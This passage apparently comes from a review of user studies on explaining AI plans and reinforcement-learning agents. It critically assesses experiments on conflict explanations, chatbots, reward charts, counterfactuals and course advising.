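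An end-user who only wants to decide about today's delivery may not care about this distinction, because they have what they need if the alternatives show them a plan that suits them better. But this argument is weaker when prices are assigned, since a planner with the participant's price list could have computed the best plan without anyone needing an explanation. Explanations are most useful to people who haven't stated their priorities, perhaps because they have never thought about how many minutes a private area is worth. The experiment doesn't test how well such people would judge plans, because it gave everyone exact prices.

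The arithmetic also fails if the best plan is not among the alternatives, for example when this recipient sees only the corridor at half speed. This may have caused some of the remaining mistakes in the experiment, and others may be arithmetic slips, but the published results don't separate the two.

We also can't tell which part of the explanation helped. It contained the alternative routes, the differences on each objective and the robot's reason for rejecting each alternative. Participants needed only the differences to do the arithmetic, so a plain table of them might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

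### Finding a compromise oneself

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) gave explanations of conflicting goals a harder test by having people look for a good plan themselves. The planning problems involved no uncertainty. Participants chose which goals the plan had to achieve, saw the resulting plan and tried again with different goals. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for plans with more points.

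Half of the participants could also ask why a plan didn't achieve a goal and learn which other goals they would have to give up to achieve it. A single answer did not reveal the best plan, because participants had to combine many of these conflicts and weigh them by their points. This makes the experiment less open to the objection that people only had to compare two totals.

There were three tasks, each with 50 people in either group. One was about delivering packages by truck, one about a family's afternoon and one about collecting data with a Mars rover. The average score was higher with explanations in all three, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The last three columns give p-values for the difference in average scores, that is, the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect:

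| Task | Goals | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the family task, people with explanations did better from the start. In the truck task, both groups made similar progress at first, but the group without explanations slowed down earlier. In the rover task, people with explanations made faster progress at first, but the others caught up.

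Eifler and colleagues suspect that the rover task gave a null result because it was too complex for people new to the tool, which is plausible. The advantage of explanations was larger among the many participants who had already done one of the other tasks, but it was still not significant after 30 minutes (p = 0.40).

The positive results may also be inflated, because the experimenters removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. They could not do the same in the other group, which had no way to ask. They report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users and none among those who returned. People who never ask questions may also put less effort into the task, so removing them could raise the group's average even if the explanations were useless. The filter probably mattered most in the truck task, which came first and therefore had only new users. Keeping everyone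 in their assigned group would have given a fairer comparison.

The family task offers better evidence, because many of its participants were returning users and the difference was clear throughout. It also had the fewest conflicts and the most familiar setting. Explanations of conflicts thus seem to help people find better compromises in problems of moderate size, but it is uncertain whether they still help when there are a hundred conflicts.

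People without explanations also described what they would have liked to know. About 16% of their answers were requests for something like the conflicts that the other group could see. Another 14% were questions about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. An alternative plan would answer such questions only by chance.

### Asking in ordinary language

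Fouilhé and colleagues used a larger version of the family task to test whether a chatbot makes such explanations more useful. Of the 131 participants, 66 used the chatbot. They could ask questions in their own words or choose from suggestions, and a language model put the planner's answers into ordinary sentences. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. Everyone had 15 minutes to find a plan with as many points as possible.

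The chatbot group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the template group 20.5, a difference that is not statistically significant. Ten people in the chatbot group and nine in the template group found the best plan. Individual scores varied enough that the data are compatible with the chatbot lowering scores by about 1.2 points, raising them by about 1.8, or anything in between, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

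Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also asked half as many questions with it (11.4 on average, compared with 22.8), partly because one question to the chatbot could trigger several queries. A common question was whether the plan could include any more goals without giving up those already chosen.

In the chatbot group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the template group. The questions may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned more carefully. Both groups had explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. For evidence that they are, Fouilhé and colleagues rely on the 2022 experiment, including its filter.

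### Working out what an agent values

Studies of reinforcement learning usually test whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. Knowing this is a step towards judging the agent's plans, since a user who knows that a self-driving car prioritises speed above everything else can decide not to get in.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested charts that split action values by type of reward. Their 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched an agent make 14 decisions about which of four areas to attack in a simple strategy game. A quarter of the sessions included only the charts, a quarter only maps of the parts of the screen to which the agent was most sensitive, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

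People with both aids gave significantly better descriptions than those with neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found a significant benefit when they compared everyone who saw the charts with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). But some of the people who saw the charts had both aids, so this is weaker evidence that the charts are enough by themselves.

The charts did reveal a mistake that people could not see in the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted large future penalties for attacking its own allies, although it never attacked them if it had another choice. Only eight people noticed the mistake, and all of them had seen the charts.

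Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions of the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both aids predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. Some complained that there was too much to take in. A planner that presents several alternatives, each with several objectives, could cause the same problem.

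In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people something closer to an alternative plan. Their program makes a simulated car take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps, and shows the result next to what the car actually did. Participants ranked how strongly different cars were rewarded for speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. In two studies, people who saw both the alternative paths and the reward charts did better than people who saw only one of them.

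This fits the idea that people need to know both what would happen and how much the agent values it. However, the alternative changes only one decision, so it has the same limitation as the one-step comparison in Building 1, where the recipient never sees the corridor at full speed. Participants also ranked the car's preferences without having to say which car they would want.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested pictures of slightly altered situations in which game-playing agents would have acted differently. The pictures helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but not choose the right agent for a given task. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated pictures, which may have made them less useful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who can recognise an agent's priorities will choose well.

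Comparisons may also help with moral questions about a plan. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), users could suggest a change to a robot's plan and read how the two versions differed ethically. Explanations with and without such a comparison both helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, but those with a comparison were more effective in some circumstances. This finding again concerns how well users understand the robot's principles, which they may still reject.

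### Feeling informed

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) took the easier approach in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asking 100 participants to each rate seven kinds of explanation for three routes on a map. The simplest named one move, such as going east. Others added that the move led to the shortest route or left the most options open. Longer ones listed every move on the route or only those at important decision points. The last kind combined the important moves with the reasons for them.

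People said they understood a move better when they read a reason for it. They felt they understood less when the explanation left out the unimportant moves, and 57.7% preferred the full list, while 26.3% preferred the shorter one. Chen and colleagues predicted that the combined explanation would increase understanding. It did not, although people needed less time for it than for the full list. In their summary, they still present contrastive explanations as improving understanding, which is true of the single reasons but not of the combination.

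The study is weak evidence about tradeoffs. All the routes were chosen to be short, and the reasons given for them concerned only distance and flexibility. Participants had no priorities that a route could violate, so they had no wrong plan to detect. The explanations also gave no figures for the routes the robot rejected. The sample text for the combined explanation doesn't mention another direction in an earlier version of the paper, but the published version adds "instead of other directions". If participants read the earlier wording, they never saw an explicit comparison.

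People can overrate or underrate how much an explanation helps them. In the rover task, scores did not improve significantly, yet people rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average, the same as in the two tasks where scores did. In the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered more questions correctly with the new summaries but had only a limited preference for them, perhaps because the older ones looked like familiar flowcharts.

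The course-advising study by Khan and colleagues also relied on opinions, but its participants were students, the people the program is meant to advise. Each of 37 computer science students saw five course recommendations for different situations in the model. The program had explained three of them, and human advisers the other two. In 59% of the 111 ratings of the program's explanations, students said they could understand the explanation without any other information. In 71%, they said it had told them something that helped them decide.

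Many of those who wanted more asked how likely the same outcomes were with other courses, and the researchers then added this comparison to the program. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% chose the program's and the advisers' together, 32% chose the advisers' alone, and 11% chose the program's alone.

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. Khan and colleagues rightly count this as a sign of the explanation's influence, but influence is only desirable if the recommendation suited the student. In the robot experiment, a good explanation had to persuade people to reject half of the plans. The course-advising study had no such test and no group without explanations, so the explanation may have persuaded students to accept good or bad recommendations in those nine cases.

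Most of the other disagreements came from things the model left out, such as a student's interests, career plans or the difficulty of a course. The advisers had objected to these omissions when they saw the program. A comparison with other courses would not have settled these disagreements, because it would have covered only the degree requirements.
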